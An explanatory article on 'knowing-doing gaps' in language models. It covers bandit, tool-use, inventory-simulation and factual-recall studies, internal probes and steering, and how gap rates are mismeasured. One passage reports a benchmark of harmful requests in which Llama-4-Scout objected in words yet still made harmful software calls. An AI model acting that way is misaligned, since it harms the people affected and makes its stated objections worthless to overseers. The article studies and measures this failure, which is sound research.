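# Knowing-doing gaps in language models, and whether chatbot crisis cases are among them

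## What is a knowing-doing gap, and how is one measured?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are trained on very large collections of text to continue a text piece by piece. Developers also use them as agents, which choose actions in a game, on a website or inside a company's software. Researchers have repeatedly found that a model can show it has registered something relevant and then answer or act as if it had not. They call this a knowing-doing gap.

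*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example from NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. Eating rotten food can kill a character, and climbing the stairs out of the first level ends the game at once. OpenAI's GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, and several models left the dungeon soon after starting. Yet when the researchers asked about these actions in a separate conversation, the models generally identified the danger correctly.

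A knowing-doing gap is a case in which a model shows evidence of having registered something relevant, such as a right answer, a rule, the harm in a request or the writer's distress, but its output does not reflect it. This evidence, called recognition, may be stated in a reply or in an answer to another prompt, or it may be internal, in the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Neither "knowing" nor "recognition" implies that the model is conscious or holds beliefs as a person does. A model that replies poorly to someone in crisis may have missed the distress, or it may have registered the distress and answered as though it had not, and these two failures call for different remedies.

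### From management to language models

Pfeffer and Sutton (2000) applied the phrase to companies in *The knowing-doing gap*, before today's language models existed. The two Stanford professors had spent four years comparing more and less successful firms, according to *Smart talk, too little action plagues firms, researchers say*, a Stanford University press notice from the book's release in October 1999. They argued that the gap between knowing and doing in companies was wider than the gap between ignorance and knowledge. Business people often agreed on which practices were good and admitted that they did not follow them. Pfeffer and Sutton blamed talk that takes the place of action, along with fear, internal competition, bad measurement and reliance on precedent.

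In November 2024 Paglieri and colleagues applied the phrase to language models, using it for the NetHack failures. They cite no management source where they introduce it, and the causes that Pfeffer and Sutton found in offices do not obviously apply to a program. A month later, *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) used the phrase for chess. Models with detailed chess knowledge nearly always lost to the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, and showing them more expert games did not help. They lacked "know-how", a term the paper takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished knowing how to do a thing from knowing facts about it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) then measured the gap by having a model work out in writing which of several options was best and checking which one it chose.

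The chess example differs somewhat from the rotten food example because playing well takes a further skill. A model that can explain an opening may still lose because it can't calculate four moves ahead, whereas a model needs no further skill to leave rotten food alone once it has registered that the food kills. The textbook account by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, is mostly about execution, as when a model writes a correct algorithm and then makes errors carrying it out step by step. They note that people who can explain long division also slip when they divide 12,345 by 42. The claim that a model has a knowing-doing gap is strongest when what it registered was enough to act on.

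Later papers use several names for the gap. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, keeps the original phrase for models that fail to act on what they know about their weaknesses. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), on cancer treatment decisions, uses "knowledge-to-action gap", and *Lumen-bench* (2026), on harmful requests to models that can operate software, uses "say-do gap". These papers measure the gap in quite different ways, starting with what they count as knowing.

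### Evidence in the model's own words

The most common evidence of knowledge is the model's answer to a separate prompt, as in the NetHack study. Paglieri and colleagues followed their observation with a five-question quiz on the game. They graded by hand whether each answer matched the game's wiki and, separately, whether the model concluded that a player should avoid the action, since a model can reach the right conclusion for a wrong reason. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, built a benchmark on separate prompts. They stopped 18 models from carrying out a task directly and asked which outside tools, such as a search engine or a weather service, the task required. Then they gave the models the same task without restrictions and recorded which tools the models used.

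When knowledge and action are tested in separate prompts, the results don't show whether the model was using the knowledge when it acted. A question about rotten food directs the model to the danger, while a game screen full of monsters and corridors does not. The form of the question also matters. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares two measures of grammatical knowledge, one based on the probabilities a model assigns and one based on asking it directly. Among Google's Gemma 3 models before any chat training, in the languages with the most training text, the two accuracies differed by 47.3 points at the smallest size and 7.0 points at the largest. The paper attributes this shrinking difference to a mismatch of formats that affects larger models less. Part of any gap between two prompts may also come from a format mismatch.

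Same-output evidence avoids the change of prompt because the recognition and the failure appear in one text. Often this is because the model writes a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), the text a reasoning model produces before its final answer. In the oncology study, an automatic scorer found cases in which the reasoning mentioned the correct next clinical step but the final decision did not follow it. *Lumen-bench* counts cases in which a model objects to a harmful request in words but still makes the harmful call to a piece of software.

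This is closer to a contradiction, but it still needs careful reading. A trace can include the right step as one of five options without the model settling on it, and a scorer that looks for mentions will count that as knowing. The trace also may not record how the model reached its decision. The model generates both the reasoning and the decision as text, and the decision may depend on features of the prompt that don't appear in the reasoning.

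### Evidence from inside the model

The other evidence comes from the model's internal numbers, and it requires some idea of how a model handles text. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result back in. van Duijn and colleagues write this as

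$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is that layer's computation. Because layers add to the vector and do not replace it, information from an early layer can persist to the end. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call the numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token its activations, or hidden states. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then selects one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

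A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. To build one, a researcher collects texts with known labels, such as patient messages that do or do not describe a hazard, runs the model on them and records the activations at one layer. She fits the classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activations, on some of the texts and tests it on the rest. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

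*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports such a result for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. A probe at layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls the difference a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but one figure can't be subtracted from the other because they measure different things. An AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones across all cut-offs, while a detection rate depends on the cut-off chosen. With a strict enough cut-off, even a system that ranks cases almost perfectly would catch fewer than half of the hazards. A fair comparison would set the probe's cut-off so that it raises as many false alarms as the written answers do, and then compare the two detection rates. That comparison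 may well still show a gap, but the 53-point figure doesn't measure its size.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the vector at an intermediate layer and turns it into a ranking of possible next tokens, using the conversion that the model normally applies only after its last layer. If "Paris" jumps from hundredth place to first at layer 14, the model plausibly retrieves the fact at that layer. In early layers the method often produces gibberish, because the vector is not yet in a form suited to the final conversion.

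Both methods produce decoded evidence, meaning that an outsider can read the information from the model's activations. This does not establish that the model uses the information, and researchers dispute how far a successful probe shows that a model knows anything.

Causal evidence addresses that question by intervening. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model twice, once on a prompt that produces the behaviour of interest ("The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris") and once on an altered prompt that does not. She then repeats the altered run, but copies in the activations of one component from the first run. Van Duijn and colleagues define the effect as the share of the lost probability that the copy restores:

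$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P(\text{patched}) - P(\text{altered})}{P(\text{original}) - P(\text{altered})}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of the target answer in that run. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 in the original run, 0.1 in the altered one and 0.7 after the patch, the effect is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. A value near 1 means that the copied activations suffice to bring the answer back.

Steering is a less precise intervention. The researcher adds a vector to the model's activations while it generates text and observes whether its behaviour changes. The vector might be the average difference between the model's activations on hazardous messages and on harmless ones.

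An effect of this sort shows that the information can change the output, but not that it did so in the case that went wrong. A strong enough intervention may also produce changes that never occur in ordinary use. If the recognition does influence the output and the output is still wrong, something else must have outweighed it, and patching the recognition does not identify what.

### Counting the gaps

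Whatever the evidence, each case falls into one of four cells.

| | Acts rightly | Acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognises** | Knows and does | Knowing-doing gap |
| **Does not recognise** | Right by luck or by another route | Ignorance |

Filling in the table requires judging both recognition and action in the same case. The NetHack quiz is not enough for this because it tests what a model knows in general, not what it recognised on the turn when it ate the food. The standard for right action also needs care, especially in long tasks where good decisions can turn out badly. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark for agents in such tasks, therefore compares each agent with a statistical decision-maker that has the same information, so that agents are not faulted for missing what they could not have inferred.

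The natural measure is the share of cases that fail in action, counted only among cases in which the model showed recognition. Call it the conditional gap rate:

$$P(\text{acts wrongly} \mid \text{recognises}) = \frac{\text{recognises and acts wrongly}}{\text{all cases recognised}}$$

Many studies report a simpler measure, which is accuracy on a test of knowing minus accuracy on a test of doing. An invented example shows the problem with this measure. A gas supplier receives 100 letters, all reporting leaks. For each letter, an examiner asks each of two models whether the letter describes a danger, and separately has the model send the letter to either the emergency desk or the ordinary one.

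| | A: emergency desk | A: ordinary desk | B: emergency desk | B: ordinary desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognises the danger** | 50 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| **Does not recognise it** | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Both models recognise the danger in 60 letters and send 50 to the right desk. The raw difference is 10 points for each, even though model B acts on what it knows less often. Model A misroutes 10 of the 60 letters it recognised as dangerous, a conditional gap rate of 16.7%, and model B misroutes 30 of 60, or 50%.

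Cases in which a model both recognises and acts rightly count towards both accuracies, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves the number of gap cases minus the number of cases that the model got right without recognition, here 10 − 0 for model A and 30 − 20 for model B. Each success without recognition offsets one gap case, so enough of them bring the difference to zero or below. Negative values occur in practice. On tasks that need no outside tool, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o an average score of 24.37 for judging which tools it needed and 46.48 for using them. It would be odd to conclude that the model had a gap of minus 22 points, or that it never acted against a correct judgement.

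The bottom row of the table shows that Model B misroutes half of the letters it did not recognise. It also misroutes half of those it did, so recognition makes no difference to where a letter goes. Model A misroutes every letter it did not recognise. A conditional gap rate of 50% would mean something different if the model failed in 95% of the unrecognised cases, because recognition would then be preventing many errors, though still not enough.

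*PaperGuide* (2026), on an agent that reads scientific papers, measures the gap conditionally, as the share of correctly reasoned steps that end in a wrong choice. It uses a bandit task, in which a model repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The trained agent reasoned correctly in 16.5% of all steps, and both reasoned and chose correctly in 8.3%. For an ordinary model of the same size, the figures were 13.7% and 5.7%. Gap cases therefore made up 8.2% of all steps for the trained agent and 8.0% for the ordinary model, which makes the trained agent look slightly worse. Among correctly reasoned steps, however, the trained agent chose wrongly in 49.7%, compared with 58.4% for the ordinary model.

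Published percentages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing their denominators. The oncology study found a knowledge-to-action gap in 3.1% to 9.1% of all items, depending on the model, rather than of the items where the model named the correct step. If a model named the correct step but failed to follow it in 9 of 100 items, its conditional rate would be 10% if it had named the correct step in 90 items, but 30% if it had named it in only 30.

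*Lumen-bench* measures in the opposite direction, starting from what the model did and counting how often it also objected. Meta's Llama-4-Scout paired a harmful action with an objection in 137 cases. That is 50.37% of the 272 cases in which it made a substantive call to a piece of software, or 59.31% of the 231 in which the call was harmful. Neither percentage gives the chance that an objection fails to stop the action, because both leave out cases in which the model objected and made no substantive call. Claude-Haiku-4.5, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so their shares are undefined rather than zero.

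## Do models carry out the choices they work out?

Bandit tasks test this without a user to please or a moral question to weigh. The player has a limited number of button presses to collect as much reward as possible. Each of several buttons gives a random reward around a fixed average that the player does not know. A greedy player always presses the button with the best average so far and may never discover a better button.

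The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, avoids this by scoring each button on its average reward plus a bonus for being little known:

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the button's average reward, $n$ is the number of times the player has pressed it and $t$ is the total number of presses on all buttons. The player presses the button with the highest score. Suppose that after 12 presses, button A has averaged 0.6 over 10 presses and button B has averaged 0.5 over 2. A's bonus is about 0.70 and B's is about 1.58, so their scores are 1.30 and 2.08. UCB therefore picks B, while a greedy player picks A for its higher average. A button that hasn't been pressed has an $n$ of zero and an infinite bonus, so UCB tries every button once before it repeats any.

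### Calculating the scores and pressing another button

Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, play 64 such games of 50 steps each. At every step, the prompt told the model to write down the UCB rule, calculate the scores and choose accordingly. The model often got the exact square roots and logarithms wrong, so the researchers counted its reasoning as correct if the button it scored highest was the one with the highest true score. The reasoning was correct 87% of the time according to the main text of their 2025 paper, and 89% according to an appendix. For steps with correct reasoning, the paper reports figures of 21% for pressing the top-scoring button and 58% for pressing the greedy one. It is unclear whether these are percentages of the correctly reasoned steps or of all steps, but the conditional gap rate is between 76% and 79% either way.

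In these figures, the "greedy" button is the one with the highest UCB score among those the model has already pressed. Once the model has tried every button, the greedy button also has the highest score overall and pressing it counts as right, so a greedy press can be an error only while some button remains untried. In the 58% of cases, the model had given an untried button the top score and then pressed one it had already tried.

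The paper includes one such response. After 11 presses, all on blue or green, the model wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores because it had not tried them. It then wrote that green had the highest score, which it put at 1.47, and pressed green. In this step the model carried out the choice it had stated, but that choice was wrong by its own numbers because the untried buttons had higher scores. The published percentages don't separate errors of this kind from presses that contradict a correctly stated choice.

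Most of the shortfall does seem to come from untried buttons. On its own, Gemma 2 27B tried about 65% of the buttons in ten-button games and 45% in twenty-button games. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it came close to matching UCB.

They also used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote out its reasoning and chose a button, and the training made it more likely to produce the kinds of reasoning and choices that had earned more reward. After 30,000 updates, both models came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The smaller one also tried more of the buttons, and an extra reward for each untried button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. The paper claims that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but it measured the gap only in the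 27B model, which it did not train this way. The smaller models became better players, but the results don't show that they followed their own calculations more often.

*PaperGuide* tried to narrow the gap by training small models to draft a plan and then follow it, with separate rewards for the draft and the final solution. On questions about scientific papers, the trained models were more efficient and no less accurate.

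### Deciding whether to use a tool

Tests of tool use cover much newer models. Li and colleagues asked 18 models which tools a task required, then watched which tools the models used. They report a directional gap, which is the share of tasks a model judged correctly but handled wrongly, minus the share it judged wrongly but handled correctly. On 310 tasks that cannot be done without tools, the gap was +42.58 percentage points for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B that answers directly and +1.96 for a version that reasons first.

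The two versions still differ when failures are counted task by task instead of by subtracting one overall score from another. The direct version mishandled 45.2% of the tasks for which it had named the right tools, and the reasoning version mishandled 4.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model turn a correct judgement into the matching tool call. But DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons first, had a directional gap of +44.51 on the same tasks. The results also look different on the 398 tasks that need no tool, such as translating or summarising a text. The table gives the conditional gap rate for both kinds of task, calculated from the published percentages.

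| Model | Tasks that need tools | Tasks that need none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, direct | 45.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 4.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 10.5% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 6.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 | 22.3% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2% | 82.2% |

The 21.9% for the direct version of Qwen3 is based on only about 32 tasks, because that model seldom judged correctly that it needed no tool. The reasoning version judged this correctly about three times as often, but still usually called a tool. These errors are mild and mostly waste calls, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning still completed 96% of the tasks that needed no tool.

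Li and colleagues use one fixed list of what each task requires, but this depends on the model, since a strong model can do sums without a calculator that a weak one gets wrong. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore determined separately for each of four small open models which questions required a tool. They ran each model ten times on every question without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. Then they offered each model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for 817 factual questions. The models made the wrong decision about whether to call a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama 3.2 3B needed it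 but didn't call it on 39.0% of them.

These results don't establish a knowing-doing gap, because a model may not have detected that it needed the tool. To check, Cheng and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it needed the tool. In the two models they traced in detail, the probe's prediction was correct in most of the cases where the model made the wrong decision. A second probe predicted whether the model would call the tool. In the late layers, just before the model produces its first token, the two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the activations. The same was true of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

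Steering along the second direction reversed between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, depending on the model and the task. The researchers had no comparable causal test for the first direction, so it is unknown whether the models use that information. The probe may also be detecting something simpler than a model's estimate of its own ability, such as how hard a problem looks. Harder arithmetic problems tend to have more digits or terms, and the probe did worse on factual questions, whose wording gives little indication of their difficulty.

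Even so, the researchers could use this information to reduce errors. When they forced or blocked the tool call according to the probe, Qwen3-8B's error rate on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. Removing the calculator altogether would have achieved much of that gain, since Qwen3-8B needed it in only about 14% of the problems. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is more convincing because that model needed the calculator in about 41% of the problems, so removing it would not have helped. Using the probe still cut its error rate from 37.8% to 14.8%.

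Another experiment in the same paper tests more directly whether models carry out their choices. Cheng and colleagues had each model first say whether it needed a tool, and then answer the question. On arithmetic, the models acted against what they had said in only 2.1% to 19.6% of cases, though on factual questions the figure reached 36.4% for Qwen3-4B. The models mostly followed their stated choices, but those choices were often wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, said it needed no tool for any of the factual questions, and then never searched. Asking also changed the decision to call a tool in up to 49% of cases, so the experiment does not show what the models would have done unasked.

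### Seeing the problem and ordering the wrong amount

Longer tasks put more steps between recognising a problem and dealing with it. In *STOCKTAKE*, a model manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions affect its costs, including demand, port congestion and a supplier's health, and the model has to infer them from noisy weekly reports. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and normally takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. The model must write down its reasons for every order, and a second model checks which hidden problems the first model mentions.

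The benchmark scores a model's costs against those of two automatic players. A simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores all the warning signs scores 0, and a statistical player that gets the same reports as the model scores 1. In one scenario the simple rule spent $9,101, the statistical player $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude spent $562 less than the simple rule and the statistical player spent $2,169 less, so Claude scored 562 / 2,169, or 0.26.

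Four models from 2026 each played 50 scenarios once.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

The models were about equally good at spotting trouble, usually in the week it began, but differed widely in how well they dealt with it. Two of them did worse on average than a rule that ignores the reports. The paper relates this to a study of strategic games, where models' internal estimates of an opponent were often accurate but only weakly linked to their moves.

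*STOCKTAKE* also reports that models ran out of stock in 24% to 34% of the weeks when they had correctly named a problem. This can't serve as a conditional gap rate. In troubled weeks when they had named nothing, the models ran out less often (11% to 19%), presumably because worse problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier. The measure also misses overreaction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure, but responded by fixing its freight rates for four weeks, flying in stock and ordering 80 more units, when it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week. It finished with a score of −1.45.

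Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in the scenario where it scored 0.26. It recognised that the port was becoming congested and stopped ordering by sea. By week 22 its shelves had been empty for two weeks, and it had 104 units in transit, held up by the congestion. It wrote that "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized pipeline" and ordered nothing. As with Gemma's green button, the model acted on its stated conclusion, but it had drawn the wrong conclusion from facts it had stated correctly.

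To decide how much to order when a port is congested, a player has to estimate how long the congestion will last and compare the costs. The statistical player had an advantage here because it used the simulation's true probabilities, while the models had only a description in words. In most of these failures, therefore, the model seems to have lacked a skill it needed to use what it knew, rather than working out the right choice and then not making it.

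GPT-5.4 named quality problems in its reasons, yet in 63% of the scenarios that contained them it never paid the $40 to inspect a shipment. This may not show a failure to act, because skipping the inspection may well have been the right decision for shipments of fewer than about 45 units, roughly two weeks of normal demand. Below that size, an inspection costs more than it saves in repairs, even at the worst defect rate of 6% and $15 to repair each faulty unit.

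## Do models hold correct answers they do not give?

A model may understand a situation correctly and still lack the skills to manage stock. Factual questions mostly avoid this problem, because a model that has the answer only needs to write it down. Researchers have therefore used plain factual questions, with no user pushing a mistaken opinion, to look for correct answers inside models that give wrong ones.

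Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, extracted answers from models' activations without training on the correct answers. They completed each yes-or-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activations for both versions. Exactly one version is true, so they searched for a way to turn the activations into two probabilities that add up to 1 and stay away from 0.5. They used the correct answers only to score the results and to decide which end of the scale meant "yes". Across five models, this method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy on that model's activations did not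 fall. The misleading questions had little effect on most of the other models.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on labelled examples to detect wrong answers. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They then had each model answer every question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. This helped most where the model showed no preference for the right answer, raising accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. But when a probe trained on one kind of task was tested on another, it rarely did better than a simple measure based on the model's output probabilities. This counts against the idea, which Burns and colleagues had found promising, that models have one general internal signal of truth.

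### Ranking answers the model does not give

A probe that detects errors may only be picking up uncertainty, and knowing that one answer is wrong does not reveal the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore used a stricter test. They collected many possible answers to the same question, paired every correct answer with every incorrect one, and measured how often the correct one scored higher:

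$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

The scores can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability that it writes the answer or the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They can also come from a probe that reads the model's activations while it processes the question and a candidate answer. If the probe yields a higher $K$ than any score based on outputs, the paper counts the difference as hidden knowledge.

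One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which makes the question harder than it looks. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
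| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, although it gives even its favourite a score below 0.5.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best score based on outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every incorrect one when the researchers added it to the list. Some of these successes may be luck, since a random ranking of the correct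 answer and five wrong ones puts the correct one first one time in six. Luck is less likely when the model has given many different wrong answers.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 attempts raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers also supplied the correct answer wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%. The models therefore never wrote many of the correct answers that the probe could identify.

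### When the prompt contains the right answer

In a multiple-choice question, the model only has to select the answer, not produce it. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) gave models such questions and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the choice. They trained two probes on these activations at each layer, a knowledge probe to predict the correct option and a prediction probe to predict the option the model would choose. They then compared the knowledge probe's choices with the model's on new questions.

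They then tried to bring the two into line with a correction called KAPPA, which changes the residual stream while the model is answering. In its basic form, the new vector is

$$h' = h + W(W^\top W)^{-1}(s_{\text{know}} - s_{\text{pred}})$$

where $h$ is the original vector, $W$ holds the weights of the prediction probe, and $s_{\text{know}}$ and $s_{\text{pred}}$ are the two probes' scores for the options. Suppose that the prediction probe gives option A a score of 3 and option B a score of 1, while the knowledge probe gives them 1 and 2. The score for A has to fall by 2 and the score for B has to rise by 1. The formula finds the smallest change to the vector that makes the prediction probe's scores 1 and 2. The later layers then work from the altered vector, which should lead the model to choose B.

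The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, of the knowledge probe, and of the model when KAPPA changes six layers.

| Benchmark | Model alone | Knowledge probe | Model with KAPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | 76.3% | 73.5% |
| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | 89.1% | 76.8% |
| BBQ (stereotypes about religion) | 67.6% | 78.1% | 68.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (algorithmic reasoning) | 45.1% | 50.7% | 50.1% |
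| BIG-Bench Hard (language) | 59.6% | 63.5% | 60.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

The gap nearly disappears on tests of knowledge. The probe scored 3.4 points higher than Llama on humanities questions from the MMLU benchmark. On social science, science and engineering, and medical questions, the difference ranged from 0.6 points in Llama's favor to 0.2 points in the probe's favor.

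These differences are again one accuracy minus another, but the paper also reports how often the model and the probe chose the same option. On TruthfulQA, they did so 62.1% of the time. Together with the accuracies, that implies a conditional gap rate for Llama of between about 26% and 38%. On MMLU's science and engineering questions, the same calculation gives at most about 8%.

The large gaps on BBQ may come from how the probes were trained rather than from hidden knowledge. The correct answer to about half of BBQ's questions is that the text does not settle the matter. Llama chose this option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38% to 51%. The probes were trained on labelled questions from the same benchmark, so they may have learned how often this option is correct, information that was not available to Llama. Probes for TruthfulQA could have learned similar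 patterns in that benchmark. Most probes did not work well on other benchmarks, although KAPPA with TruthfulQA probes increased agreement on the BBQ age questions by 5.7 points.

KAPPA closed most of Llama's gap on TruthfulQA, but only about a quarter of Qwen 2.5 7B's. It raised Qwen's accuracy from 58.8% to 64.1%, compared with the probe's 80.1%. When Qwen answered the questions in its own words, KAPPA raised its accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%.

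The results on GSM8K show that hidden answers can account for very little of a shortfall. Qwen chose the right option for 47.8% of the mathematics problems, and the probe's accuracy was only 50.3%. Without options to choose from, the model solved 91.6%, presumably because it could write out its working, so most of the multiple-choice shortfall came from having no chance to calculate the answer.

### Signs of an error without the right answer

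A model's activations may indicate that it is about to fail even if it has no correct answer to give. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, before it wrote any code. A probe used these activations to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the task's tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Predictions from prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the part of the activations that varied linearly with prompt length, the probe still scored 0.842.

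The study did not control for difficulty, so this probe, like the one for tool use, may only detect that a task looks hard. Di Cicco also cut off each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly predict which tasks need a longer program than that.

There is little sign that the model had correct programs that it failed to write. Its first attempt failed on 266 tasks. Di Cicco then gave it up to four more attempts at each task, with its earlier code and the error messages to work from, but it solved only 20 of the 266. A developer could use the probe to flag code that needs checking, but not to find the correct code.

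Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, looked for signs that a model had registered a mistake earlier in the text. They gave small Qwen and Llama models two- to four-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong result in an earlier step, for example by adding two numbers that should have been multiplied. They tested one of the Qwen models twice, with and without a reasoning trace. In all five set-ups, a probe separated the problems with planted errors from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. Its AUROC was still above 0.91 on types of error missing from its training examples.

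The same probe could not predict whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong. It scored between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. This result rests on relatively few cases, because a planted error can only count as the cause of a wrong answer if the model solves the problem without it, and the models solved just 23% to 31% of the clean problems without a reasoning trace.

In their replies, the models almost never hinted at the planted errors. They never expressed doubt without a reasoning trace, and the Qwen model did so in 1% to 2% of cases with one. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models nearly always chose the top or bottom of the scale. Goel and colleagues report that answers with high and low scores were wrong about equally often, but they do not give the error rates.

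This is a gap between registering an error and mentioning it, although the models were asked for a confidence score, not whether an earlier step was wrong. The planted errors also do not explain most of the wrong answers, because the models often got the arithmetic wrong without them. When the researchers had the models redo the earlier step, the share of problems flagged by the probe fell from 96%–100% to 32%–39%, but the number of correct answers did not rise to match.

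### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Another explanation, from Google researchers, is that a model may have stored a fact in training but fail to retrieve it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, using only the models' replies.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two followed the order of the article, such as where Oasis played their first show, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. The model answered each question eight times, and the researchers counted a question as a success if more than half of the answers they could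 grade were correct.

By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered directly, and 11% to 12% even when they reasoned first.

Some of this difference may come from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of the two storage tasks, but it counted as recalled only if the model succeeded on all four questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each task and question would appear to have stored 99% of the facts and recalled only 66%.

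The comparison between direct and reverse questions avoids this problem because the same rule applies to both. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the questions followed the article's order and 74.0% when they reversed it. With four possible answers to choose from, none of the 13 models did noticeably worse on the reverse questions. The models could recognise the connection in either direction but had more trouble producing the answer in reverse.

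Reasoning first also helped mainly with stored facts. When models designed to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. For facts they had not stored, the figure was only 5% to 15%, according to *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), Google's own summary of the work. Since the questions needed no chain of deductions, the researchers conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored.

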